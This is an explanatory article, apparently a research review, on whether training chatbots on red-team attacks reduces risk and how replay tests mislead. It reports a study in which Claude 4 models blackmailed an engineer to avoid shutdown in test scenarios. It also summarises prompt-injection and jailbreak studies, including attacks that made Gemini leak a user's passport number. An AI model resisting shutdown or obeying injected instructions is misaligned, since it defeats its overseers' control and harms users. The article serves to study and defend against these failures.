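Clear labels matter too. Meta found that the quality of its Llama 3 safety data was more important than the quantity, and that its human-written examples contained errors, especially where the policy was subtle. Automated attackers add to the problem because they earn a reward for any reply the grader counts as a failure, even a reasonable reply to an ambiguous request. Wallace and colleagues found that their attackers commonly exploited such cases.

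The attacks should also be difficult, but not impossibly so. In the reinforcement learning that Zheng and colleagues use, the model writes several replies to the same prompt, eight by default, and training favours those with above-average rewards. If all eight earn the same reward, none is above average and the model learns nothing from the prompt. The program therefore keeps only prompts that produce a mixture. If the model has probability p of a safe reply each time, then

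P(prompt is kept) = 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

A prompt that the model handles safely half the time has a 99 per cent chance of being kept, compared with about 8 per cent for one that it handles safely 99 per cent of the time.

This selection is useful for training, but it makes the collection a badly distorted sample. Suppose a model handles 900 harmful requests safely 99 per cent of the time and another 100 safely half the time. Its overall failure rate across the 1,000 requests is 5.9 per cent. The program would keep about 70 of the easier requests and 99 of the harder ones, and on those the same model would fail about 30 per cent of the time, five times its overall rate.

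Developers also choose the proportions of different kinds of prompt to suit the training. One stage of Qwen's training in *ReSI* used 2,046 harmful prompts and 2,046 harmless ones, a balance that helps a model to tell them apart but doesn't reflect what users ask. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who design, build or reuse red-teaming datasets. They point out that practitioners write these prompts to provoke failures, whereas many other datasets record what people do naturally, and that the choice of prompts and categories determines which harms a dataset covers. A developer who knew how often each kind of prompt occurs in real use could correct the proportions, but this would not add harms missing from the dataset.

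## Does training on attacks reduce failures beyond those attacks?

A retrained model usually does well on the attacks it trained on, as Llama 2 did in Meta's replay tests. To learn whether it has improved more generally, researchers have to test it on something else. They can try new attacks from the same source, which resemble the training attacks, or run a fresh campaign to find failures in the retrained model. They can also use a different attack method or another kind of test. The measured improvement usually gets smaller as the test differs more from the training attacks, though not always.

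### One retrained model, three tests

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) reports all three kinds of test on one model, Llama 2-chat 7B. The model is old and small by current standards, but few studies make the tests so easy to compare.

Rainbow Teaming is a program that searches for attack prompts and stores them in a grid of 100 cells, one for each combination of ten kinds of harm and ten styles of attack. Each cell keeps only the most effective prompt found for that combination. After 2,000 steps, about 92 per cent of the prompts in the grid drew an unsafe reply from Llama 2-chat 7B, as judged by GPT-4. A typical attack would succeed much less often, since the program discards weaker prompts. The 92 per cent is closer to the share of combinations for which the program can find a working prompt.

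The researchers ran the search 15 times and got 1,500 prompts. They used the prompts from 12 runs for training and kept the 300 from the other three for testing. A larger Llama 2 model wrote safe refusals to the training prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned the smaller model on those refusals. On the 300 held-out prompts, the attack success rate then fell from 92 to 0.3 per cent, or about one prompt. With Llama Guard as the judge, it fell from 95 to 0.7 per cent, or about two prompts.

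Dividing the prompts by run was sensible because the program makes new prompts by rewriting old ones, so prompts from the same run are often closely related. However, all 15 runs used the same program, grid and target, so the held-out prompts were new examples of a type already in the training data. The program had also written them for the old model and had not adapted them to the retrained one.

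Retraining cut the success rate on the held-out prompts by a factor of about 300. But when the researchers ran the search again on the retrained model, the success rate was 39 per cent, down by a factor of 2.4.

Comparisons between models help to explain the gap. Prompts that the program found for Mistral 7B worked on that model 96 per cent of the time but on the original Llama 2-chat 7B only 1 per cent of the time. Llama 2 had never trained on those prompts, and a search aimed at Llama 2 itself succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. A model can therefore resist nearly every attack written for a different model and still be very vulnerable to attacks written for it. Mistral's prompts were an extreme case, since on average prompts found for one model worked about half as often on another. The retrained Llama 2 was much more like the original than Mistral was, so the training probably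 caused most of the drop to 0.3 per cent. But a new search could still succeed often against a model that resists nearly all the old attacks.

The researchers also tried a different attack method, PAIR, on 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark, JailbreakBench. PAIR's success rate fell from 14 per cent to zero. This is the study's best evidence of transfer, because the model had not trained on any PAIR attacks. It had apparently learned something that didn't depend on the Rainbow Teaming prompts.

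PAIR's zero after the retraining is limited evidence, though, because PAIR was already the weaker attacker. Before the retraining, it had found 14 working prompts covering 11 of the 100 requests, while Rainbow Teaming had found 66 covering 41. That version of PAIR also wrote its prompts with the same language model that Rainbow Teaming used, so the two methods weren't fully independent. PAIR presumably searched for new prompts on the retrained model; if it only replayed its old ones, the result would mean much less.

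The retraining had little effect on the model's general performance. Its scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge fell by less than one percentage point, and its average helpfulness score fell from 0.518 to 0.513. But training on 1,200 examples achieved only somewhat more than a written instruction. When the researchers put one of Meta's old safety instructions in front of each prompt instead of retraining the model, a new search succeeded 51 per cent of the time, as judged by GPT-4. That instruction also made the model refuse some harmless questions.

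### Gemini under new attacks

Google found a similar gap in a production model. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 on thousands of successful prompt injections. They left some of the software tools Gemini can use out of the training data to test whether its resistance carried over to those tools. For example, they included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

They first tested Gemini 2.5 on 1,799 prompts containing attacks that their programs had developed against Gemini 2.0. The prompts involved five tools, none of them in the training set. The attacks had succeeded 92 per cent of the time against Gemini 2.0, compared with 18 per cent against Gemini 2.5.

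The researchers then had three attack programs search for new attacks on Gemini 2.5 itself. An attack counted as successful only if Gemini used the tool to send the user's passport number to the attacker. The success rates of the best attacks, in per cent, changed as follows between Gemini 2.0 and Gemini 2.5:

| Attack program | Email (in training) | Calendar (not in training) |
|---|---:|---:|
| TAP | 99.8 → 53.6 | 100 → 94.6 |
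| Actor Critic | 66.2 → 40.8 | 96.8 → 59.6 |
| Beam Search | 74.8 → 4.2 | 98.6 → 0 |

Shi and colleagues report an average reduction of about 47 per cent, which matches the average drop in percentage points across the six comparisons. The average drop was similar for both tools, 47.4 points for email and 47.1 for the calendar. By this measure, Gemini's resistance carried over very well to a tool that it had not trained on.

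An attacker, however, can choose the method that works best. TAP still succeeded on the calendar 94.6 per cent of the time, barely less than before. Finding its best calendar attack took 2,160 queries on Gemini 2.5, down from 4,320 on Gemini 2.0. The average is a reasonable way to judge whether the training generalised, but the highest figure in each column matters more to a company that expects determined attackers.

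Shi and colleagues acknowledge that without the new searches they would have overestimated how robust Gemini 2.5 was. Some of the fall from 92 to 18 per cent may have been unrelated to the safety training, because attacks often work less well when transferred to a new model. The new searches don't isolate the effect of the training either, because Gemini 2.5 was also more capable than Gemini 2.0, which the researchers think probably made attacks in ordinary language harder to defend against. The same three programs supplied both the training and test attacks. Shi and colleagues say the training may offer some protection against other methods, but that the amount is "unquantifiable".

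Old attacks are sometimes stronger than new ones. In an earlier experiment, the researchers added eight defences to Gemini 2.0 and attacked each with all three programs. In 8 of the 24 cases, attacks developed against the undefended model did better than those developed against the defended one. The researchers suspect that some defences gave the programs misleading feedback, so the search missed attacks that would have worked. A failed search may also partly explain Beam Search's zero on the calendar. This is a good reason to run both old and new attacks and to report the results of each.

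Wider research on defences has produced similar results. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that Nasr and colleagues showed in 2025 that attackers can get past most existing defences when they know about them.

### How long it takes to find the next failure

An attack success rate doesn't measure how much work each success took. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research measured that work directly in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022). The researchers built a system to continue short stories without injuring any of the characters. One language model proposed the next sentence, and a classifier rejected sentences it judged to contain an injury. Contractors tried to write injuries that the classifier would miss.

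The researchers trained the classifier on attacks that contractors had written by hand, then added machine-made paraphrases of those attacks, and finally attacks that contractors had written with a software tool. Contractors took an average of 13 minutes to find a failure in the original classifier with the tool, and 20 minutes without it. With the fully trained classifier, they took 26 minutes with the tool and 44 without it. The 44-minute figure is uncertain (95 per cent confidence interval 31 to 67 minutes), but the increase is clear.

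Training on one type of attack also gave some protection against another. Classifiers trained only on the handwritten attacks and their paraphrases already took longer to beat with the tool. In this main comparison, the researchers randomly assigned contractors to classifiers each day and didn't tell them which one they were attacking, so the contractors' skill or expectations are unlikely to explain the difference.

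Attacks that beat the final classifier worked nearly as well on its predecessors, so the remaining failures were mostly old weaknesses that the training hadn't fixed. The contractors' later attacks tended to be borderline cases, such as a passage that only implied a past death, but the researchers found more blatant failures when they used the tool themselves. They attribute this partly to having used different strategies. The 26-minute figure therefore measures how hard the classifier was for these contractors to beat, and part of the gain may have come from the classifier learning to recognise their style of writing.

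Ziegler and colleagues also tested the classifiers on 100,033 ordinary story passages that were not written as attacks. People judged 2,447 of these to contain injuries, and the original and fully trained classifiers each missed two. The researchers reasonably concluded that the training had not harmed ordinary performance, but the test also showed no benefit. It could hardly have detected one with so few failures, because halving the failure rate would have reduced the expected number of misses only from two to one. The rate was this low partly because the researchers had made the classifiers cautious enough to reject about a quarter of harmless passages.

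### Twenty rounds instead of one

Redwood's classifier went through only three stages of training, and more rounds might have produced broader improvement. *Dynabench* (2021), which describes a platform for collecting attacks over several rounds, reports that two earlier short projects fixed some of their models' blind spots but left the models well below human performance. In a study by Kaushik and colleagues, a single round of adversarial data helped only on adversarial tests.

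Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, therefore ran 20 rounds. The models had to decide whether a statement followed from a passage. The researchers used only ten passages to make so many rounds affordable. One group of crowdworkers wrote statements to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. A second group tried to fool a model that never changed, and a third wrote statements without any model to fool. Each group wrote 550 statements per round.

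The final test was a set of about 1,000 statements that researchers had written about the same passages, meaning them to be difficult but not writing them against a model. For the first four rounds, the ordinary statements from the third group made the best training data. By the end, the statements written against the changing model were best, and a model trained on them made 26 per cent fewer errors than one trained on the ordinary statements. This is encouraging because the test statements were not attacks. It also suggests that a developer who stops after a few rounds may be stopping too early.

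The best model got only 84.4 per cent of the answers right, compared with 93.2 per cent for people, even after training on about 700 statements per passage. The advantage also seems to have been limited to those ten passages. On two standard tests that used other texts, models from all three groups scored about the same as the starting model. A company can't limit its users to ten subjects, so the results on other texts are probably more relevant to a general chatbot. The task was very different from resisting harmful requests, though, so the exact figures shouldn't be applied there.

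### Good behaviour on the test, and elsewhere

The clearest recent example of narrow improvement comes from Anthropic. Its Claude 4 models sometimes misbehaved in fictional scenarios designed to provoke bad behaviour, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to train this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. Before the new training, the model misbehaved 22 per cent of the time on average across three scenarios, which offered opportunities for blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

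The researchers first had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios closely resembling the test, and fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which it had resisted the temptation. The failure rate fell only to 15 per cent. They then used transcripts in which the model had also reasoned about its ethics and values, and the rate fell to about 3 per cent. With nearly three times as much of this data, it was about 1 per cent.

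This training worked very well on the test itself. But the researchers also ran automated audits, held out from the training, that look for a wider range of misbehaviour. On those audits, training on near-copies of the test did not reduce misalignment, the researchers' word for behaviour that conflicts with what the developer intended. They therefore call such training risky, warning that such methods "reduce our ability to detect misalignment without substantially reducing misalignment in general". The blackmail scenario had been useful because it exposed a broader problem. If a developer removes only the blackmail, that problem remains and the scenario no longer reveals it.

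This happened to some extent in a released model. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the near-copies, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained this way.

More general training did reduce failures in situations unlike the training data. In one dataset, users described their ethical dilemmas and Claude gave them careful advice. Claude never faced the temptation itself and had no tools to act on it. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice (a token is a word or part of a word) worked as well on the original test as training on about 85 million tokens of near-copies of that test. The model trained on the advice also did best on the overall measure of misbehaviour in an older version of the automated audit. In a separate experiment, Anthropic trained a model on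 documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow and stories about AI systems that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent.

The advice data wasn't completely independent of the test. Claude generated it from a summary of the behaviour that worried the researchers, and they used the three test scenarios to compare many versions of their training data. The audit results are therefore better evidence of transfer than the 1 per cent misbehaviour rate. The quality of the reasoning in the replies seems to have mattered more than the choice of scenario. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to follow Anthropic's principles more closely, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent, hardly better than with no new training.

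Kutasov and colleagues do think narrow training is sensible for a narrow problem, such as a weakness to one particular jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training). But it is hard to know whether a failure is narrow. A red team's report can show that an attack worked, but it usually can't show how many other failures have the same cause.

A later experiment produced more encouraging results for training against tests. Anthropic had Claude look for ways to reduce ten kinds of failure in other models, including deception and violations of privacy. Claude proposed a method, trained a model, tested it on public benchmarks and tried again, making more than 150 attempts in one run on deception. The best methods also worked on benchmarks that Claude hadn't been shown, and on Petri, a program that probes models in simulated conversations, even though so many attempts could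 have favored methods that worked only on the benchmarks Claude used.

The two results are compatible. Anthropic judged each method on several benchmarks, usually three to five for each kind of failure, so a trick that worked on only one benchmark would have scored poorly. The withheld benchmarks also measured the same kind of failure as the ones Claude had used, whereas the audits in *Teaching Claude Why* covered a much broader range of failures. Anthropic describes tests like Petri as only proxies for real-world misbehaviour.

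### Attackers that keep changing

Developers can keep changing the attacks if training on a fixed collection improves a model too little. *DARWIN* (2026) compares the two approaches for a guard, a separate model that screens requests. It tests each guard on families of attack excluded from that guard's training. An early guard let 54 per cent of these attacks succeed. Further training reduced the rate to 49 per cent with a fixed pool of attack strategies, 38 per cent with a growing pool, and 26 per cent when the attacker also adjusted to the current guard. The attacker's newest strategies still had success rates of up to 84 per cent against older guards.

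Other studies also found that a changing attacker produces better training data. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), a model that trained alongside a learning attacker scored 17.33 per cent better on safety than one that trained against a static attacker. An attacker that trained alone converged on a few clusters of similar attacks, while one that trained against a learning defender kept producing much more varied attacks. In the GPT-Red experiments at OpenAI, Wallace and colleagues found that defenders became more robust on held-out tests when the attacker was also learning than when it stayed fixed.

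Attack data added almost nothing to the performance of *AttentionSwitch* (2026), a defence that adjusts some of the components a model uses to relate words to each other. It rejected 96.58 per cent of attacks on average after training on three families of harmful prompt, and 96.44 per cent after training only on plain harmful requests, with no disguise or other attack technique. The defence may have learned to recognise the harmful request underneath the attack, which would explain why it transferred so well. But it also refused about 10 per cent of the prompts in a test of excessive caution, whichever data it had trained on.

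### How far the improvement reaches

Training on attacks makes models harder to break with new attacks, and the improvement is fairly consistent, at roughly twofold, when someone searches again with a method like the one used in training. Rainbow Teaming's success rate fell by a factor of 2.4. The average across Google's six comparisons fell from about 89 to 42 per cent, a factor of 2.1, and Redwood's contractors took about twice as long to find a failure. These are different measures of very different systems, so the agreement may be partly luck. Still, a developer who has trained once on a collection of attacks should probably expect a roughly twofold improvement against new attacks, even if the old ones now almost never work. Repeated rounds of training against a changing attacker can do better.

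Transfer to other methods and situations is much less predictable. In attacks on Gemini's calendar, PAIR's success rate fell to zero while TAP remained almost as effective as before, and the developers could not have predicted this difference from success rates on old attacks. Broad improvements in behaviour seem to require training that teaches a model why a reply is better, with examples from well outside the test. Redwood's experiment found no reduction in the rare failures that happen when nobody is attacking, but its sample was far too small to detect a small improvement.

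## Why do found failures stop measuring risk once a model has trained on them?

A model that has trained on a collection of attacks may resist nearly all of them and still fail often against new ones. In the Rainbow Teaming study, the failure rate was 0.3 per cent on held-out prompts but 39 per cent under a new search for attacks. Several effects can produce such a gap, and each needs a different remedy.

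### Fixing only what the testers found

Suppose a chatbot has 100 types of failure, and each attempt by a tester has a 0.0005 chance of triggering any given type. About 5 per cent of attempts (100 × 0.0005) then produce a harmful reply. After 1,000 attempts, the chance that the testers have seen a given type is

1 − (1 − 0.0005)^1000 ≈ 0.39

so they have found about 39 of the 100. The developer repairs all 39 perfectly and leaves the other 61 as they were. A replay test now shows a failure rate of 0 per cent, but new attempts still produce a harmful reply about 3 per cent of the time (61 × 0.0005).

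In this example, the repairs are complete and the judge makes no mistakes. The replay test leaves out the other 61 types only because testers can't store attacks they haven't found.

The remaining risk also depends on how common each type of failure is. Suppose instead that the chatbot has 10 common types, each with a 0.004 chance of occurring per attempt, and 100 rare types, each with a 0.0001 chance. The overall rate is again 5 per cent. In 1,000 attempts, testers will probably find all the common types and about 10 of the rare ones. After perfect repairs, new attempts succeed about 1 per cent of the time. The replay test shows zero for both chatbots, though one is three times as risky as the other.

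Testers of real models don't seem close to running out of failures. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. For every model, the number of successes rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. If the participants had been using up a small stock of failures, the successes would have slowed. But the steady rise doesn't prove that people kept finding new types of failure, because the organisers removed only exact duplicates, and 63 of the successful attacks they later analysed were slight variations on one template.

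### Attacks that fail on the second try

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a harmful reply one time and a harmless one the next. Suppose a prompt gets a harmful reply 20 per cent of the time. A tester happens to get a harmful reply and records a successful attack. When the developer replays the prompt, the reply will be harmless 80 per cent of the time, even if nobody has changed the model.

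Real collections contain prompts of many kinds. If a prompt has probability p of getting a harmful reply, and testers try each prompt once and keep the ones that worked, the expected failure rate when they replay those prompts on the unchanged model is

(average of p²) / (average of p)

because a prompt has to succeed once to enter the collection and again to count as a failure on replay. Take the earlier mixture of 900 requests with p = 0.01 and 100 with p = 0.5, where the first round produces about 59 harmful replies. Replaying those 59 prompts on the same model produces about 25 harmful replies, or 43 per cent. A developer who had trained the model in between, however badly, could report that 57 per cent of the known failures had gone away.

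The remedy is to replay the same prompts on the unchanged model as a control. Suppose a retrained model gives harmful replies to 10 of 100 recorded prompts. If the unchanged model gives harmful replies to 90 of them on replay, the training probably reduced failures a great deal. If it gives 20, the training has halved the failure rate on these prompts, and if it gives 10, there is no sign that the training had any effect. Likewise, how much of Llama 2's 90 per cent figure is due to training depends on how often the earlier version would have resisted those prompts on a second try.

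Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured how large this effect can be. They took 62 successful attacks on three models and replayed each one three times on every model. The table gives the percentage of replays that succeeded:

| Model the attack first beat | On Claude Opus 4.6 | On GPT-5.4 | On Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44 | 14 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 69 | 72 |
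| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 5 | 74 |

The attacks succeeded in 125 of 186 replays (67 per cent) against the model they had originally worked on, so a third of the failures disappeared without any training. For Claude Opus 4.6, more than half disappeared, though that figure comes from only 12 attacks.

The automated judge adds further randomness. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) gave their judge identical input twice, and it changed its verdict on 4.7 per cent of pairs. The model's replies to identical prompts also differed 6.3 per cent of the time, even though they had set it to always choose the most probable next word, which should have made its replies repeatable.

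Even the results of a complete new search depend partly on chance. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack program three times against a model with no safeguards, where it succeeded on about 74 per cent of harmful requests. The average correlation between pairs of runs was 0.62, which implies that about 10 per cent of the requests that worked in one run didn't work in the next. They used these runs as a control for seven safeguards. With five of them, the attack success rate was within the margin of error for the unprotected model.

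Running the unchanged model as a control corrects for chance, but the attacks still come from a search for one model's weaknesses. In the table, attacks that had beaten Gemini worked about 14 times as often on Gemini as on GPT-5.4. When Jain and colleagues had attackers write new attacks for each model, the success rates were 16.8 per cent for Gemini and 9.5 per cent for GPT-5.4, less than a twofold difference. A company that switched from Gemini to GPT-5.4 and relied on a replay test would greatly overestimate the improvement. (The bias should be smaller when a company retrains its own model, since the new version has more in common with the old one.)

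*APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that make payments, gives a similar warning. At three of its levels, 83 of 2,809 replayed attacks got an unauthorised payment out of at least one of 14 models, and none worked on more than five. Anyone who switched models to escape a known attack would probably succeed but "gain no general protection".

### Learning to recognise the attacker

Suppose a contractor writes 1,000 attacks and opens nearly all of them with the same polite paragraph. The developer trains a model on a random 800 and holds out the other 200. The model learns to refuse any request that opens with that paragraph. Its failure rate on the held-out prompts falls from 30 per cent to 1 per cent, while attackers who write differently still succeed 30 per cent of the time.

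The held-out set shows that what the model learned extends beyond the 800 training prompts. But because the 200 test prompts contain the same paragraph, the developer can't tell whether the model has learned to recognise harmful requests or the contractor's style.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a filter that blocked improbable-looking text. It stopped all 100 prompts from one attack method and none of the 100 from another, which wrote fluently. The filter would have scored perfectly on a held-out set from the first method. Nobody had trained it on either method, but a model that trains on only one could learn an equally narrow rule. The strongest safeguard they tested, a separate model that screened prompts and replies, cut the success rate of the fluent attacks from 74 to 3 per cent, but a different attacker with a thirtieth of the search budget succeeded against it 19 per cent of the time.

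A developer can reduce the problem by holding out whole sources of attacks, such as everything from one team or one attack method. When Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with other attackers, they held out entire scenarios and classes of attack that had worked before. This test is much harder, but it is also smaller than the number of prompts suggests. A developer with attacks from five sources has only five examples of how its model handles an unfamiliar source, even if each source supplies a thousand prompts.

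### Looking at the same test too often

Developers can also make a test understate risk without training on any of its prompts. Suppose a company makes 20 versions of a chatbot, all with a true failure rate of 10 per cent, tests them on the same 200 held-out prompts and releases the version with the lowest score. If the versions' mistakes are independent, the released version will probably score about 6 per cent, although its users will still face a failure rate of 10 per cent.

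*The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) illustrates the same problem with a cartoon about scientists who test jelly bean colours for a link with acne. The usual test of statistical significance lets through 5 per cent of false findings, so if the scientists test enough colours, one will eventually pass. With 20 colours and no real link, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent.

The problem can get much worse when developers design each model after seeing how the earlier ones scored, which is called adaptive overfitting. If a developer designs t models before testing any of them on N examples, luck can raise the best score by an amount that grows roughly as √(ln t / N). If the developer sees each score before designing the next model, that amount can grow as √(t / N), according to *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021). With 100 models and 10,000 examples, these expressions come to about 0.02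 and 0.1. With 200 examples, they come to about 0.15 and 0.7. These figures give only the scale of the worst case, but they show that a small test set becomes unreliable after fewer models. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) argues that testing many models at once is little cause for concern because machine-learning test sets typically have at least ten thousand examples. Held-out sets of attacks are often much smaller. *ReSI*, for example, used 128 requests to choose between candidates.

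Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated the effect in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, using data with no pattern to learn. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 random numbers and a random label, so no method could be expected to predict the labels of new examples more than 50 per cent of the time.

A simulated analyst looked for numbers that happened to correlate with the label in the training data and kept those that correlated in the same direction in the held-out data. The analyst then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier, which appeared to be more than 63 per cent accurate on the held-out data. The analyst had used the held-out data only to check each number, but 10,000 checks made them useless for the final test.

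Dwork and colleagues' remedy, the reusable holdout, limits what the analyst learns from each question about the held-out data. The analyst can study the training data freely but has to send questions about the held-out data to a program called Thresholdout, which computes the answer on both sets. If the two answers differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the training answer, so the analyst learns only that the two are close. Otherwise, it returns the held-out answer with random noise added. After the answers have differed by more than the threshold a fixed number of times, B, the program stops answering.

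The researchers proved that, with probability at least 1 − β, all the program's answers to m questions will be within τ of the truth until it stops, provided that the number of held-out examples is at least of the order of

(ln(m/β) / τ²) × √B

leaving out constants and a smaller logarithmic factor. The first part is what an analyst would need if all m questions were fixed in advance, and √B is the price of letting each question depend on earlier answers. Because m appears only inside a logarithm, the analyst can ask an enormous number of questions as long as few of them reveal a disagreement.

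Red teams would struggle to use this guarantee directly. The constants are large, and even Dwork and colleagues used looser settings in their experiment than the proof requires. The proof also assumes that the held-out examples are a random sample of the population that matters, which is rarely true of attacks. But the principle is useful on a small scale. A test will stay informative for longer if the training team learns only whether its model passed than if it sees every failed prompt.

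There is also good evidence that repeated testing does less damage in practice than the theory allows. Researchers collected new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two sets of labelled photographs that the field had reused for years. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 per cent on ImageNet, but *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) reports that differences between the old and new photographs largely explained the drop. ImageNet models also kept nearly the same ranking on the new data, which *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes as surprising. A study of about a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle also found little overfitting.

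These results reassure someone choosing between models more than someone judging risk, because a ranking can stay the same while every score is too good. ImageNet's many categories may also have limited overfitting, since research cited in *The Benchmark Lottery* found that overfitting is harder when there are many possible answers. A judge of harmful replies often has only two possible answers. If a slightly different set of photographs can reduce accuracy by more than 10 per cent, a different group of attackers could easily have a larger effect.

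This problem is an instance of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The number of stored attacks that succeed against a chatbot is a reasonable measure of risk until the developer starts trying to reduce that number, because blocking those attacks is usually easier than making the chatbot safer overall.

Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models*, cite Goodhart's law as one reason Google DeepMind tests its models before release on prompts that the development team can't see. They also warn that benchmarks have a limited "shelf-life". The public benchmark JailbreakBench may be an example. After its creators released their stored attacks, one method's success rate on OpenAI's GPT models fell to about 5 per cent; on GPT-3.5 it had been between 44 and 50 per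 cent. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) says safety patches probably caused the fall. An outsider can't tell from the 5 per cent alone whether OpenAI had repaired the underlying weakness or just blocked those prompts.

### When two attack success rates are comparable

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) sets out the conditions for a fair comparison. It treats an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on which harmful requests matter, what the attacker can do and what counts as success.

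They say a comparison is meaningful if it meets two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence, which means the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing. For example, a doctor wouldn't compare two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one. The second is measurement validity, which means each success rate is a good estimate of its underlying probability.

Published comparisons often lack coherence because the attackers had different numbers of tries. One study reported success rates of 89 per cent for its own method and 31 per cent for a rival, but its method had 392 tries at each request and the rival had one. A method with a 1 per cent chance of success per try would have a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

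Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found a similar effect without using any attack method. When they put 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2 once each, a language model acting as judge flagged none of the replies as harmful. When they put each request 100 times, the judge flagged at least one reply for half of the requests. Some of these flags may be mistakes, since a judge that wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless replies has a 63 per cent chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless replies.

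The judge's mistakes can also make a measurement invalid. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

(share of harmful replies flagged) × α + (share of harmless replies flagged) × (1 − α)

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each give harmful replies 50 per cent of the time, and the judge correctly classifies about 80 per cent of each system's replies, but the measured rates are 46 and 60 per cent. This happens if the judge flags 76 per cent of harmful replies and 16 per cent of harmless ones from the first system, and 90 per cent of harmful replies and 30 per cent of harmless ones from the second.

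A before-and-after test often fails both conditions even when it uses the same prompts and judge. The earlier figure usually comes from people or programs that could try again and adapt, and the later one from replaying their prompts, which allows neither. Jain and colleagues' attackers succeeded in at most 1 per cent of contests on the first try, but in 8 to 17 per cent within 15 tries. In a smaller experiment with 15 tries, attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the model's replies won 13 of 36 contests, while those who couldn't won none.

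Chouldechova and colleagues point out that when developers add a benchmark to a model's training data, testers can no longer use it to compare the old and new versions, even if they follow the same procedure.

Training may also change the judge's error rates. Suppose the true failure rate is 10 per cent before and after training, and the judge always flags 90 per cent of harmful replies. Before training, the model's refusals are wordy and the judge wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless replies. Training makes the refusals short and clear, and that figure falls to 1 per cent. The measured failure rate drops from 18 to about 10 per cent, although the model is no safer.

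Real judges can disagree by far more than this. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks in less common languages and measured a success rate of 96 per cent with a judge that only looked for refusal phrases, but 2.7 per cent with the language model as the judge. Of the 50 replies they read from one model, 31 only translated the request back into English.

The prompts may not be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten "political activities" prompts from a published test and judged that answering would clearly violate the relevant policy for only one. A developer could improve its score on such a test just by making the model refuse legitimate questions more often.

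### What a replay test is good for

Chouldechova and colleagues don't apply their conditions to red teaming that serves only as an "existence proof", which shows that a failure is possible without estimating how common it is. Replay tests, which rerun stored attacks against a chatbot, are valuable for a similar reason. They work like regression testing in software, where engineers keep the tests that exposed old faults and rerun them after every change. If a stored attack works again, the repair was incomplete or a later change has undone it, unless the judge is mistaken.

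Blocking known attacks also has some value in itself, because attackers copy each other. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, variations on a single template worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models, so a model that reliably resists that template is safer against anyone who copies it.

A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, even about the stored prompt. A prompt that still gets a harmful reply 20 per cent of the time has an 11 per cent chance of passing all of ten replays, and a developer would need 14 replays to bring that chance below 5 per cent. With enough replays, the developer can show that this version of the model, with these settings and by this judge's standard, rarely gives a harmful reply to this prompt. To credit the training, the developer also has to show that the model without that training did worse on the same replays.

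For the chatbot with 100 types of failure, a good replay test could show that all 39 repairs worked on the stored prompts, and would probably show if a later version undid one of them. Finding any of the other 61 types would take a new search.

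## What can a developer say about the risk that remains after fixes?

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a chatbot on its known failures, then tries 520 new prompts and gets no harmful replies. The failure rate may still be above zero, but the developer can use this null result to put an upper limit on it.

If the true failure rate is p and the prompts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n prompts is (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the harder it is to explain a null result as luck. The usual upper limit is the value of p at which that luck would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

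(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. For 520 prompts, the limit is 0.57 per cent, or about one in 174, with 95 per cent confidence.

Developers can also use the formula to plan a test. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how many prompts are needed to keep the chance of false reassurance below 5 per cent. A test needs 299 prompts if the true failure rate is 1 per cent, and 2,995 if it is 0.1 per cent. At the lower rate, a test with 520 prompts would find no failures 59 per cent of the time.

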